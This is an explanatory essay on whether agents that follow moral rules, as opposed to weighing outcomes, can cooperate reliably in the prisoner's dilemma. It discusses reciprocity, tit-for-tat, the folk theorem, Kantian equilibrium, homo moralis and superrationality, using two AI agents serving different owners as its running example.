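# Can agents that follow moral rules, rather than weigh outcomes, cooperate reliably?

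## Moral rules, outcomes and the prisoner's dilemma

Many moral rules, such as keeping promises, not lying and doing one's share, tell people what to do without requiring them to predict the consequences. Moral philosophers study whether agents that follow such rules can cooperate with each other and with agents that weigh outcomes. The question also belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

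Suppose two AI agents, A and B, act for different owners. Each holds one unit of something both owners value, say an hour of computing time, and can either keep it or give it to the other. A unit given away is worth 2 to the recipient, perhaps because the hour arrives when the other owner's machines are full. The agents choose at the same moment, no contract binds them, and they will never deal again. Giving the unit counts as cooperating, and keeping it counts as defecting. If both give, each ends with 2. If neither gives, each ends with 1. If only one gives, it ends with nothing and the other ends with 3.

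| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is A's and the second is B's. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (Istrate, 2020) uses the same numbers. Game theorists call this game the prisoner's dilemma, after the mathematician Albert Tucker's story about two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess against each other. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, of the RAND Corporation, had already tried out the game in 1950 by having two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row.

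### Why both agents defect

If B pays, A gets 2 by paying and 3 by keeping. If B keeps, A gets 0 by paying and 1 by keeping. Defecting (keeping) is better by one unit either way, so it is A's dominant choice, and B is in the same position. Two agents that each maximize their own payoff therefore both defect and get 1 each, when both could have had 2. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), each player needs to know only its own payoffs to reason this way, without having to guess what the other will do or even whether the other is rational.

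A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual defection is the only one in the table. An agent that switched to cooperating while the other defected would drop from 1 to 0. From mutual cooperation, either agent gains by defecting (3 instead of 2), and when only one agent cooperates, that agent gains by defecting too (1 instead of 0).

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is the only such change in the table, because any move away from (2, 2), (3, 0) or (0, 3) makes at least one agent worse off. Mutual defection is therefore the only outcome that both agents would agree to leave, although it is also the only one that is stable against self-interest. Taking turns at defecting would serve them less well than steady cooperation,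 because each would average 1.5 instead of 2.

In a social dilemma, each of two or more parties does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all do better if everyone cooperates than if no one does. The dilemma is one-shot if the parties have no later dealings, and repeated if they play again and so can reward and punish each other.

### Unselfish agents in the same table

A consequentialist agent picks the action with the best expected results by its own ranking of outcomes, and the ranking can be of any kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* counts both ethical egoism and utilitarianism as consequentialist theories. Ethical egoism ranks outcomes by how good they are for the agent, while classic utilitarianism ranks them by everyone's pleasure minus everyone's pain.

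Unselfishness sometimes removes the dilemma. If A and B both want the largest total for the two owners together, both pay, because each payment raises that total by one. With these numbers, even fairly mild concern for the other side is enough. Each payment takes 1 from the agent's own side and gives the other side 2, so an agent that counts its own side's gains in full will pay if it counts the other side's at more than half.

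But two unselfish agents can want different things. Suppose one owner is a charity that treats malaria, the other is a charity that teaches people to read, and the payoffs measure progress on each charity's own cause. Neither agent wants anything for itself, yet each still advances its charity's cause more by defecting. The dilemma requires only that the agents have what philosophers call agent-relative aims, meaning that each agent has its own, as when each parent aims at the safety of her own child. An aim is agent-neutral if it is the same for everyone, such as less suffering in the world.

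Tilley (1999), in *Prisoners' Dilemmas and Reciprocal Altruists*, gives an odder case, in which concern for the other player creates the dilemma. Two players each choose C or D. They get $20 each if both choose C and $19 each if both choose D. If their choices differ, the one who chose C gets $40 and the other gets nothing. Selfish players both choose C, which pays more whatever the other does, and get $20 each. Now suppose each player gives the other's gain a weight of 0.55 and their own a weight of 0.45. When their choices differ, the player who chose C values the outcome at 0.45 × 40 = 18, and the player who chose D values it at 0.55 × 40 = 22. D is now dominant, because 22 is more than the 20 from both choosing C, and 18 is less than the 19 from both choosing D. Both players choose D, each in effect trying to give the other $40, and they get $19 each, which both rank below $20 each. With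 equal weights, the two players would rank every outcome alike and no prisoner's dilemma could arise, though Tilley notes that they might still fail to coordinate when two outcomes tie for best.

The numbers in the table therefore measure how well each side does by the aim that its agent serves. When an agent follows a rule, its side still receives these payoffs, but they need not determine what the agent chooses. Istrate likewise distinguishes the material payoff from the quantity that the agent maximizes.

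### Kinds of moral rule

A non-consequentialist agent treats some actions as required or forbidden for reasons other than their results. According to the online essay *Deontology for Consequentialists*, these reasons may refer to a promise already made, the kind of act (a lie, a theft), the rights of the people affected, or the agent's intentions. Rules of this sort lead to quite different choices in the prisoner's dilemma.

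| | With a known cooperator | With a known defector | With a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional rule | pays | pays | pays |
| Conditional rule | pays | keeps | pays if it expects payment |
| Universalizing rule | pays | pays | pays |
| Constraint against breaking promises | pays if it has promised | pays if it has promised | pays if it has promised |
| No rule, own side's gain only | keeps | keeps | keeps |

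An unconditional rule requires cooperation whatever the other party does, so its follower pays even a known defector and ends with 0. A conditional rule protects its follower from that loss by requiring cooperation only with those who cooperate or can be expected to. With a stranger, the outcome then depends on what each party expects of the other. Two conditional cooperators both pay if each expects the other to cooperate, but if each expects the other to defect, both can keep their money without breaking the rule.

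A universalizing rule requires an agent to act as it would want everyone in the same position to act. The idea descends from Kant's test of whether one could will one's principle as a universal law. Istrate expresses the rule as a formula, in which π(x, y) is the payoff to an agent that does x while the other does y. An ordinary maximizer chooses the x that makes π(x, y) largest, while a universalizing agent chooses the x that makes π(x, x) largest, as though the other were bound to do the same. In the table, π(x, x) is 2 if both pay and 1 if neither does, so the universalizing agent pays. It pays even a defector, because its choice doesn't depend on y. In this game it therefore acts just as the unconditional cooperator does, but the two differ when a gift costs the giver more than it benefits the recipient. If paying 2 gave the other side only 1, everyone would be poorer if everyone paid,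 so the universalizing agent would keep its units while the unconditional cooperator would still pay.

A constraint forbids an action even when breaking the constraint would bring better results. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, common sense holds that Abe may not break his promise even to prevent Bert and Carl from breaking theirs, though two broken promises are presumably worse than one. A constraint affects how an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma only if it forbids defecting. An agent that may not break promises will pay if it has promised to. If it has promised nothing, it acts on whatever aims it has, which may well lead it to defect.

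### Rules rewritten as preferences

Some philosophers doubt that the contrast between rules and outcomes matters much. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that any plausible non-consequentialist theory can be restated as a ranking of outcomes, with whatever the theory treats as relevant to action counted as relevant to the ranking instead. "Lying is wrong" becomes "outcomes in which I lie rank below outcomes in which I do not", and the agent can then choose the best outcome. Abe's case requires an agent-relative ranking, in which he gives more weight to his own broken promise than to two broken promises by other people.

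The rule "always cooperate" can be rewritten in the payoff table by subtracting a penalty p from the agent's payoff whenever it defects. Defection is then worth 3 − p against a cooperator and 1 − p against a defector, while cooperation is still worth 2 and 0. If p is greater than 1, cooperation is dominant, so an agent that maximizes these payoffs always cooperates. If the same penalty applies only when the agent defects against a cooperator, the maximizer is a conditional cooperator. Jamie Dreier, among others, has concluded that a rule and its rewritten version are the same theory in two notations.

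Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, show that the rewriting can produce a ranking that explains nothing. Their example is a polite guest who does not take the biggest slice of cake. Offered a big, a medium and a small slice, she may take either the medium or the small one, but offered only the medium and the small, she may take only the small one. No ranking of the slices yields both verdicts, because the first requires medium and small to tie and the second requires small to rank higher. A ranking can yield both if "medium slice when a bigger one is on the plate" and "medium slice when it is the biggest" count as different options. But once each option's description includes the whole context, a ranking can reproduce any set of verdicts, and it explains none of them. Dietrich and List therefore call a theory consequentialist if it treats only the properties of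 the options themselves as mattering, and non-consequentialist if it sometimes treats their relation to the context as mattering too.

Two theories can also approve the same acts for different reasons. Schroeder (2017), in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, argues that no argument based on rewriting moral rules as rankings of outcomes seriously threatens a committed non-consequentialist. The paper also argues that this matters for fields such as economics and decision theory, which sometimes represent moral rules this way.

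The size of p matters for predicting what an agent will do. If p is finite, the agent will defect once the gain from defection is large enough. If no gain is ever large enough, the ranking only restates the rule. This difference is easier to see if the word "outcome" refers only to what the parties end up with, and not to which rules anyone kept. Many philosophers now use the word more broadly, to cover everything that would be true if the agent acted, but in that sense almost any conduct counts as the pursuit of outcomes.

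### Where the difference shows in conduct

A player who cooperates only for later rewards has no reason to cooperate in a round that both players know is the last. *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 94 people each played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays, with anonymous partners who changed after every game. The payoffs were 7, 5, 3 and 1, which are the table's numbers doubled, plus one. About 60% of the players behaved as one would predict of people calculating their own rewards, and began to defect in earlier rounds as the days passed. About 40% kept cooperating through the tenth round as long as their partner did, and from the second day on they earned clearly less than the others. Concern for their own earnings alone cannot explain their choices.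 A preference for fair or generous results might, and Mao and colleagues leave open whether these players have altruistic preferences or have internalized a norm.

Unobserved acts offer a cleaner test, because an experimenter can remove other people altogether. In *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025), participants moved a circle across a screen while their endowment of 20 money units fell by one each second. The instructions included a rule to wait at a red light until it turned green. Nobody enforced the rule, waiting cost about half of the money, and it benefited no one. In the version with the plainest instructions, 70% of participants waited. When the researchers asked another group whether they would wait depending on how many others did, 20% said they always would, 31% only if enough others did, and 34% never. Waiting at the light is not itself cooperation,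 but the participants who waited were also more likely to cooperate conditionally in a social dilemma, and their waiting is hard to explain by any preference about what people end up with.

The same experiment shows how much compliance depends on what it costs. Fewer participants waited (58%) when they first had to answer questions about the monetary consequences of waiting, though some of that gap may come from people who would otherwise have waited out of inattention. *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018) pooled 96 studies of the prisoner's dilemma, with more than 3,500 participants, and found that payoffs also account for much of the variation in cooperation. In one-shot games the best predictor was risk, which is what a player stands to lose by cooperating alone. In games with a fixed number of rounds it was temptation, which is what a player gains by defecting on a cooperator. Both equal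 1 in the table. Many human cooperators therefore seem to have a finite p, but we cannot tell from averages like these whether a minority would cooperate whatever the payoffs.

### What counts as reliable cooperation

Cooperation is reliable if agents still cooperate with strangers, after mistakes, under temptation, and with partners who follow different rules. A stranger is a party with no known record. A mistake may be a payment that goes astray or that the other side misreads as a refusal. Temptation grows when the 3 in the table becomes 30, when nobody is watching, or when no further round will follow.

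Reliability in this sense depends on all the agents involved, so one agent cannot guarantee it alone. An unconditional cooperator facing a defector gets 0 every time, while the defector gets 3. A conditional cooperator avoids that result but is vulnerable to error. If one of its payments is lost, its partner sees a defection, and a partner with the same rule may then be required to stop paying. Partners with different rules can fail to cooperate even when there are no errors and both follow their rules exactly. For example, an agent whose only reason to pay is a promise will defect on an unconditional cooperator that never asked for one.

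## Cooperation from calculated reciprocity

Agents that expect to deal with each other again may not need moral rules to cooperate. An agent that cares only about its own payoff can still have a reason to cooperate today, because its partner can answer a defection by defecting tomorrow. Reciprocity, which means answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, is then in the agent's own interest. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same payoff table to study arrangements that give even selfish agents a reason to cooperate, and call their approach "morality-agnostic". They object that moral instructions and moral training work only if the users or companies behind the agents choose to apply them, and that agents that learn to maximize their own payoff in one-shot dilemmas tend to end up defecting.

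### How much future is enough

Let A and B play the payoff table again and again, and let δ, the continuation probability, be the chance that another round follows the present one. Each cooperates until one of them defects, and from then on both defect forever. If A keeps cooperating, it gets 2 in every round. If it defects, it gets 3 now and 1 in every later round, so it gains 1 at once and loses 1 in each later round that takes place. The expected number of later rounds is δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which comes to δ/(1 − δ). A therefore does at least as well by cooperating when

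δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, that is, when δ ≥ 1/2.

The same calculation applies to an agent that is sure to play again but values the next round's payoff at only δ times this round's. Impatience therefore undermines cooperation just as expecting few further rounds does. A greater temptation to defect also undermines it. If the payoff for defecting on a cooperator rose from 3 to 30, the immediate gain would be 28, and A would need to expect 28 further rounds to keep cooperating, which requires a δ of 28/29, or about 0.97.

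The threat is believable because an agent whose partner will always defect can do no better than to defect too. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) credit the economist James Friedman with this use of permanent defection. They also give a prisoner's dilemma with the same threshold of 1/2, below which the only equilibrium is defection in every round.

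### The folk theorem

A δ above the threshold makes steady cooperation possible, but it also allows many other arrangements. Fudenberg and Maskin prove a version of the folk theorem for two players. It applies to any pair of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives each player more than it could secure against a hostile partner. If δ is close enough to 1, some equilibrium yields exactly those averages, and the players would want to carry out its threats.

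In the payoff table, an agent can always secure 1 per round by defecting, so any feasible pair of average payoffs that are both above 1 can be sustained in equilibrium. Suppose B cooperates in every round while A defects in every third round, and both defect forever if either departs from this pattern. A averages 7/3 and B averages 4/3. B does better by accepting this pattern than by ending it, which would bring B an average of only 1. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for any fraction of the rounds, from none to all, there is an equilibrium in which both agents cooperate in that fraction.

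This is a serious gap in the case for calculation. Even if two calculating agents have a long future together, neither has reason to cooperate unless both expect the same arrangement, and they cannot work out which one to expect from the size of δ.

### Tit-for-tat and forgiveness

Tit-for-tat, a simpler form of reciprocity, cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made it famous in the early 1980s, when he invited game theorists to submit programs for a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Tit-for-tat won, and won again in a second tournament whose 63 entrants all had the results of the first. Axelrod credited its success to four properties: it never defects first, retaliates at once, forgives a partner that returns to cooperation, and is easy for partners to understand. Its success also depended on which other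 programs entered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that it finished only fourteenth of fifty in a close replication about twenty years later.

Against tit-for-tat, a player that defects once and then returns to cooperating gains 1 now but gets 0 instead of 2 in the next round. This brings no net gain if 2δ ≥ 1, so the threshold is again 1/2. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) calls strategies "partners" if they never defect first and make full cooperation the other player's best reply. It characterizes the partners among strategies that react to the other player's last *n* moves, and shows that these partners can sustain cooperation even against an opponent with a longer memory.

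Mistakes are harder to deal with. Suppose both agents play tit-for-tat and A defects once by accident. A gets 3 and B gets 0. In the next round B copies the defection while A copies B's cooperation, so the payoffs are reversed. They keep reversing every round, and each agent averages 1.5 instead of the 2 they would get from mutual cooperation. Another mistake may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. In the long run, however rare mistakes are, each agent averages (2 + 1 + 0 + 3)/4 = 1.5, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing a coin.

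If B chose by calculating outcomes, it would let A's mistake pass. Retaliating would give B payoffs of 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on, while forgiving would give it 2 in every round, which is better whenever δ is above 1/2. So in the same conditions that make cooperation worthwhile, a player does worse by carrying out tit-for-tat's threat against another tit-for-tat player, and one that retaliates anyway is already following a rule.

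Agents that weigh outcomes can deter defection with a threat that they would carry out. In Fudenberg and Maskin's strategy, both players punish a deviation for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the original arrangement. If either player departs from the punishment, it starts again. With the payoffs in the table, one round of mutual defection is not enough to deter anyone, because the defector gains 1 immediately and loses only 1 a round later. Two rounds are enough if δ + δ² ≥ 1, which requires a δ of at least about 0.62, and three rounds require at least about 0.54. But both players have to know that a defection took place, or they will not start the punishment together.

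Generous tit-for-tat needs no such agreement. It always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and it cooperates with probability *g* after its partner defects. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that some unconditional generosity repairs the damage that mistakes do to tit-for-tat without inviting exploitation. But *g* must be low enough that a partner can't gain by defecting. A partner that defects once gains 1, then loses 2 in the next round with probability 1 − *g*. If the future is very long, defecting brings no net gain as long as 2(1 − *g*) ≥ 1, so *g* can be at most 1/2. A partner that always defects would average 3*g* + (1 − *g*), which also exceeds the 2 from mutual cooperation when *g* exceeds 1/2.

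At that limit, a mistake leads on average to one retaliatory defection, and as mistakes become rarer, the payoffs of two generous players approach 2 per round. With a shorter future, the limit falls to 1 − 1/(2δ), which is about 0.44 when δ is 0.9 and zero when δ is 1/2. Agents whose future is barely long enough to sustain cooperation therefore cannot sustain it if they forgive any defections. Very frequent mistakes also weaken the case for generosity, because the best reply to a partner whose moves are close to random is to defect every time.

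### Where the calculation fails

When no further round can follow, δ is 0 and a calculating agent defects. Letting one party move first does not change this. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart, so each could help the other. The farmer whose corn ripens later expects no help once his neighbour's harvest is in, so he gives none, and both lose their harvests.

Two calculating agents will also defect throughout a longer series if they know which round is the last. In the tenth of ten rounds, both defect because no round follows. In the ninth, each knows that the other will defect in the tenth whatever happens now, so cooperating gains them nothing and they defect again. This reasoning, called backward induction, extends to every earlier round, and the two agents end with 10 each instead of 20. Even if they don't know which round will be the last, the argument can start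 from an upper limit on the number of rounds, provided that both know the limit, each knows that the other knows it, and so on.

But backward induction relies on strong assumptions. The players must trust each other to reason correctly through every step and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, must keep expecting rational defection from a partner that has cooperated in every round so far. People also don't behave as the argument predicts. Backward induction predicts no cooperation at the start, whatever the game's parameters. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, combined a meta-analysis of earlier experiments with a new experiment and found that the parameters had a significant effect on cooperation at the start.

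In theory, the problem disappears when players don't know when the game will end. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds can make cooperation an equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues also treat this uncertainty as crucial, and toss a weighted coin after each round to determine whether the game continues.

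Calculated reciprocity is also less reliable when defections can go unnoticed. Suppose B notices a defection only with probability *m*, and never mistakes cooperation for defection. The expected loss from defecting falls to *m*δ/(1 − δ), and the threshold for δ rises to 1/(1 + *m*). If B notices half of all defections, δ must be at least 2/3. If B notices one in ten, δ must be at least about 0.91. If B notices none, no future is long enough to deter defection, so a calculating agent defects whenever it is sure that nobody will find out.

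### Altruists with different causes

These failures don't depend on selfishness. They also affect the two agents that serve different charities, one treating malaria and the other teaching people to read. Each agent can either add 1 to its own cause or, because it has what the other needs, add 2 to the other's.

These choices produce the payoff table, so the altruists also need a δ of at least 1/2 and have the same problem in a known last round. Altruism may even make defection easier to justify, since patients or pupils, rather than the agent, would bear the loss from cooperating with a defector.

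A shared aim removes the dilemma. If both agents want the largest total gain for the two causes, they will help each other even in a last round that nobody observes, though they can still fail to coordinate when two plans look equally good.

But the two agents must agree on how much each cause matters. Suppose both want to do the most good, but the first believes a unit of malaria treatment is worth ten units of teaching, and the second believes the reverse. By its own estimate, each does 10 units of good by helping its own cause and 2 by helping the other. So both again help their own causes, although by either estimate helping each other's causes would have done twice as much good.

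The online essay *Coalition Dynamics as Morality* describes the ideal as a single team with one combined aim, but says that this is not always possible and that others can exploit a pure altruist who values everyone equally. An agent that maximizes the joint total will keep helping a partner that serves only its own cause, just as an unconditional cooperator would.

### A small chance of a committed partner

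Agents that weigh outcomes can avoid the constant defection that backward induction predicts if they are slightly unsure about each other. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) study a game between two players, A and B, with a known number of rounds. B assigns a small probability *q* to A being able to play only tit-for-tat, though A is in fact as self-interested as B.

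If A ever departs from tit-for-tat, B learns that A is a calculator. Backward induction then applies, and both get 1 in every remaining round, so A has a reputation to protect. With *n* rounds left, B can cooperate until A first defects. Compared with mutual defection, B then gains 1 in each of the *n* rounds if A really is committed to tit-for-tat, and loses at most 1 in total if A is not. B can therefore expect at least *qn* − 1 more than from mutual defection. If A imitates tit-for-tat, it never finishes more than 3 behind B, so A can also expect a surplus that grows with *n*. By departing from tit-for-tat, A can gain at most 2 over mutual defection, and only once.

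For the payoff table, Kreps and colleagues' bound is 8/*q* + 2 rounds. A plays exactly as a committed reciprocator would while more rounds than that remain. If *q* is 10%, the bound is 82 rounds however long the game is, so in a game of a thousand rounds A imitates a reciprocator for more than nine-tenths of the game. B may defect occasionally, but the number of rounds in which anyone defects also has a limit that does not depend on the game's length. In any equilibrium that no other equilibrium Pareto-improves on, neither player defects until near the end.

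The bound does not guarantee any cooperation in a ten-round game, though Kreps and colleagues point out that it is loose. With slightly different payoffs and a partner certain to play tit-for-tat, their formula allows defection in the last ten rounds, but an agent that weighs outcomes would defect only in the last round.

The doubt can be indirect. B may know that A is a calculator, but if A is not sure that B knows, A will keep up the imitation and B will play along, because both profit from it. The kind of partner that B has in mind matters more than how direct the doubt is. Kreps and colleagues also consider players who each suspect that the other may enjoy mutual cooperation so much that it would rather not defect on a cooperator. This suspicion makes lasting cooperation possible but, unlike a suspected commitment to tit-for-tat, does not guarantee it, because a player with that taste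 still defects if it expects defection.

Fudenberg and Maskin show that even an arbitrarily small chance of meeting a committed player can support any outcome the folk theorem allows, including lopsided ones, depending on what that player is committed to doing. A small chance of meeting a rule-follower therefore helps agents who weigh outcomes to cooperate only if the rule is cooperative.

Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the reputation model in an experiment and judged that it predicted behaviour well. A learning model used by Mao and colleagues predicts that cooperation among a rational majority can be permanently kept from unravelling by a large enough minority of players who cooperate to the end as long as their partner does. Guttman's *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation* offers an explanation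 for the uncertainty in the reputation model, using an evolutionary model with both rational actors and tit-for-tat players. Calculators therefore have good reason to want rule-followers around, because the chance of meeting one can sustain cooperation among calculators.

### Reciprocity from calculation and from duty

An agent may also reciprocate because it believes it owes cooperation to those who cooperate. Its moves match those of an agent that calculates its own payoff until the end of the game. In a ten-round game against a partner committed to tit-for-tat, the calculating agent does best by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth, while the agent acting from duty cooperates in all ten.

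| Ten rounds | First agent's total | Second agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| Two dutiful reciprocators | 20 | 20 |
| A dutiful reciprocator and a calculator that knows its partner's rule | 18 | 21 |
| Two calculators, each certain that the other is one | 10 | 10 |

A calculator earns most when it meets a dutiful partner, but two calculators that recognize each other as calculators earn half as much as two dutiful agents. Calculators also defect where dutiful agents cooperate when one round carries an unusually large temptation, or when a defection would go unnoticed. Nine rounds of cooperation do little to help a partner predict the tenth, because a calculator also has good reason to cooperate in the first nine.

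A defection in the last round does not reveal an agent's motive either, because a dutiful reciprocator may also defect if it expects its partner to do so. *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation* reports an experiment that addresses this problem. Participants played a repeated game of uncertain length and knew, in each round, whether that round was the last. The experimenters chose parameters under which standard theory could not explain cooperation as part of an equilibrium.

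## Acting as one would want everyone to act

In a game that it will never play again, a calculating agent defects, but an agent that follows a universalizing rule cooperates because it asks a different question about its own conduct. *Universalizing and the we*, by Studtmann and Gouri Suresh (2020), distinguishes the Nash question, which is what would happen if I changed my behaviour and nobody else did, from the Kantian question, which is what would happen if everyone changed. Under the payoffs in the table, an agent that asks the Nash question has reason to defect, and one that asks the Kantian question has reason to cooperate.

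The economist John Roemer built a theory of cooperation on the second question. In his simple Kantian equilibrium, which Kordonis (2016) describes in *A Model for Partial Kantian Cooperation*, all players take the same action, and each prefers this to everyone switching to any other action. Mutual cooperation is the only simple Kantian equilibrium in the table. This equilibrium doesn't depend on a second round, reputation or the chance of being found out, so agents who reason this way should cooperate in exactly the cases where calculated reciprocity fails.

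### How much weight the rule needs

Few agents are likely to ignore their own payoff entirely. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, therefore describe an agent that mixes the two questions. With π(x, y) again the payoff from doing x while the other does y, *homo moralis* chooses the x that maximizes

u = (1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x).

The degree of morality, κ, runs from 0 for a purely selfish agent to 1 for one that considers only what would happen if the other agent acted as it does. Alger and Weibull arrived at the formula by asking which preferences natural selection would favour. They found that it would favour a κ equal to the population's assortativity, which is how much more likely agents are to meet their own kind than they would be under random matching.

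Suppose A is such an agent. If A expects B to cooperate, it values cooperating at 2 and defecting at 3(1 − κ) + κ, or 3 − 2κ. If it expects B to defect, it values cooperating at 2κ and defecting at 1. In both cases A cooperates when κ is greater than 1/2. The threshold doesn't depend on what A expects B to do, because cooperating always lowers A's own payoff by one unit, and if B did the same, A's payoff would rise by two units, which A weights by κ. An agent above the threshold will therefore cooperate even with a known defector and receive a payoff of 0.

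Istrate, citing Alger and Weibull, states that *homo moralis* behaves selfishly in prisoner's dilemmas unless κ equals 1. The calculation above and an example in Alger and Weibull's paper both contradict this. In the example, the payoffs are 7 for defecting on a cooperator, 5 for mutual cooperation, 3 for mutual defection and 2 for cooperating alone. Two agents with the same κ both defect if κ is at most 1/4 and both cooperate if it is at least 2/3. Between those values, each cooperates with a probability that rises with κ and reaches 2/3 when κ is 1/2.

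A larger temptation raises the threshold. If the payoff for defecting on a cooperator were 30 instead of 3, an agent that had to choose one action or the other would cooperate with an expected cooperator only if κ were at least 28/29. A calculating agent needed the same minimum δ in the repeated game, because the two conditions are the same equation. In the repeated game, δ is the weight that A gives to the mutual defection that will follow if it defects, whereas κ in the one-shot game is the weight that it gives to a mutual defection it only imagines.

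With a temptation that large, though, a universalizing agent may no longer want everyone to cooperate. If both agents can randomize, each does best when both cooperate about 52% of the time. Exactly one of them then collects the 30 about half the time, and each averages 8.26 instead of the 2 they would get from always cooperating. A universalizing agent that can randomize will always cooperate only if two cooperators together get at least as much as a cooperator and a defector together. The payoff table meets this condition, since two cooperators get 4 in total and a cooperator and a defector get 3.

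### Universalizing an act or a strategy

Cooperating with a known defector, which looks like a serious weakness, depends on what the agent universalizes. In the table both agents choose at the same time, so A can universalize only "cooperate" or "defect". Suppose instead that a coin flip decides who moves first, and that the second agent sees the first one's choice. A now needs a strategy that covers both roles, including how to reply to cooperation and to defection.

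If everyone cooperated when moving first and returned cooperation when moving second, everyone would get 2. How they would have replied to a defection wouldn't matter, because nobody would defect. The moral part of A's utility is therefore the same whether A forgives defectors or defects in return, while the selfish part is higher if A defects in return. Against a partner that always defects, an agent with a κ of 0.6 still cooperates if it moves first, and does worse as a result, but it defects if it moves second.

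Van Leeuwen and Alger (2023), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, derive the same pattern for an agent with a κ of only 0.2, in four of the six sequential prisoner's dilemmas they study. The agent cooperates when it moves first, and when it moves second it returns cooperation and punishes defection. So a universalizing agent can look like an unconditional cooperator when both players choose at once and like a conditional one when they take turns, because moving second lets it see a partner's defection and protect itself.

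### Universalizers and altruists

With the payoffs in the table, a universalizer and an altruist both cooperate above a threshold of 1/2, but for different reasons. The threshold applies to κ for *homo moralis* and to the weight on the other side's gains for the altruist. Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026) point out in *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* that agents in a Kantian equilibrium each maximize their own payoff. These agents differ from selfish ones in what they suppose about everyone else's behaviour, and they need not care about anyone else's gains.

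In an example that the economist Ariel Rubinstein suggested to Alger and Weibull, this makes the universalizer a worse partner than an egoist. Two people each choose X or Y. If they choose alike, both get nothing. If they differ, the one who chose X gets 2 and the one who chose Y gets 1. In a certain country everyone always chooses X, so everyone gets nothing. A selfish visitor chooses Y, which earns the visitor 1 and the local partner 2. A wholehearted altruist would also choose Y. A visitor with a κ of 1 asks what everyone should do, concludes that everyone should toss a coin, and so chooses X half the time. The local partner then averages only 1. The universalizer does badly here by ignoring what people in that country actually do.

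Kordonis compares Kantian cooperation with altruism in a fishing game in which each boat's catch reduces the others' returns. Each Kantian fisher imagines that some fraction of the others is bound to follow the same strategy. If that fraction is a half, each fisher's effort is 0.286, compared with 0.333 for selfish fishers and 0.25 under the best common policy. Altruists with the same parameter settle at 0.300, and Kordonis concludes that Kantian cooperation is more effective than altruism. That conclusion depends largely on how one measures altruism. With the parameter at a half, Kordonis's altruists put a weight of 3/4 on their own costs and 1/4 on the others', so they give the others only a third of the weight they give themselves. If they gave the others half as much weight as themselves, their effort would also be 0.286.

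### Choosing to reason this way

Studtmann and Gouri Suresh treat Kantian reasoning as a choice. In their model, agents that adopt it receive a psychic payoff equal to the payoff from mutual cooperation, whatever the other player does. In the payoff table this is 2, even for an agent that cooperates alone and gets nothing materially. If both agents reason this way, their material payoffs are a Pareto improvement on the Nash equilibrium.

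The psychic payoff explains how an agent could be content with having done its part, but it doesn't explain as well why a calculating agent would adopt moral reasoning. Suppose A chose between moral and selfish reasoning by comparing the psychic payoff of 2 with what it could get by defecting. It would reason morally if it expected B to defect, because 2 is more than 1, and selfishly if it expected B to cooperate, because 3 is more than 2. Two such agents would both defect if each expected the other to cooperate. The rule can therefore secure cooperation only if an agent follows it even when it could gain by defecting against someone who complies.

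### When one agent's choice is evidence about the other's

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter reached the same conclusion as Roemer without appealing to morality, through a kind of reasoning he called superrationality. He argued that if reasoning determines the answer to a problem, everyone who reasons correctly will arrive at it independently. Two agents in identical positions who both know this can rule out the outcomes in which they act differently. That leaves mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and both agents prefer mutual cooperation.

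Real agents are seldom sure that they reason alike, but the argument also works with probabilities. Let *p* be the probability that B cooperates if A does, and *q* the probability that B cooperates if A defects. A expects 2*p* from cooperating and 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*, from defecting. It therefore cooperates when

*p* − *q* > 1/2.

If A thinks B is 80% likely to cooperate if A cooperates and 20% likely to if A defects, A's expected payoff is 1.6 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting. At 70% and 30%, cooperating is worth 1.4 and defecting 1.6. Cooperating is therefore better only when A's choice is strong enough evidence of B's. Even if A thinks B is 95% likely to cooperate, A should defect if that likelihood is the same whatever A does.

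A common objection is that A's choice doesn't cause B's. B has decided, or will decide, independently, and A gets one unit more by defecting whatever B does. A defender of superrationality replies that a good decision takes account of everything one would learn from making it. Philosophers have long disputed whether such evidence gives a reason to act when there is no causal influence. Istrate notes similar criticism of Kantian optimization. Jon Elster considers Kantian optimization a form of magical thinking, in which agents act as if they could influence what is outside their control, and Robert Frank speaks of voodoo causation.

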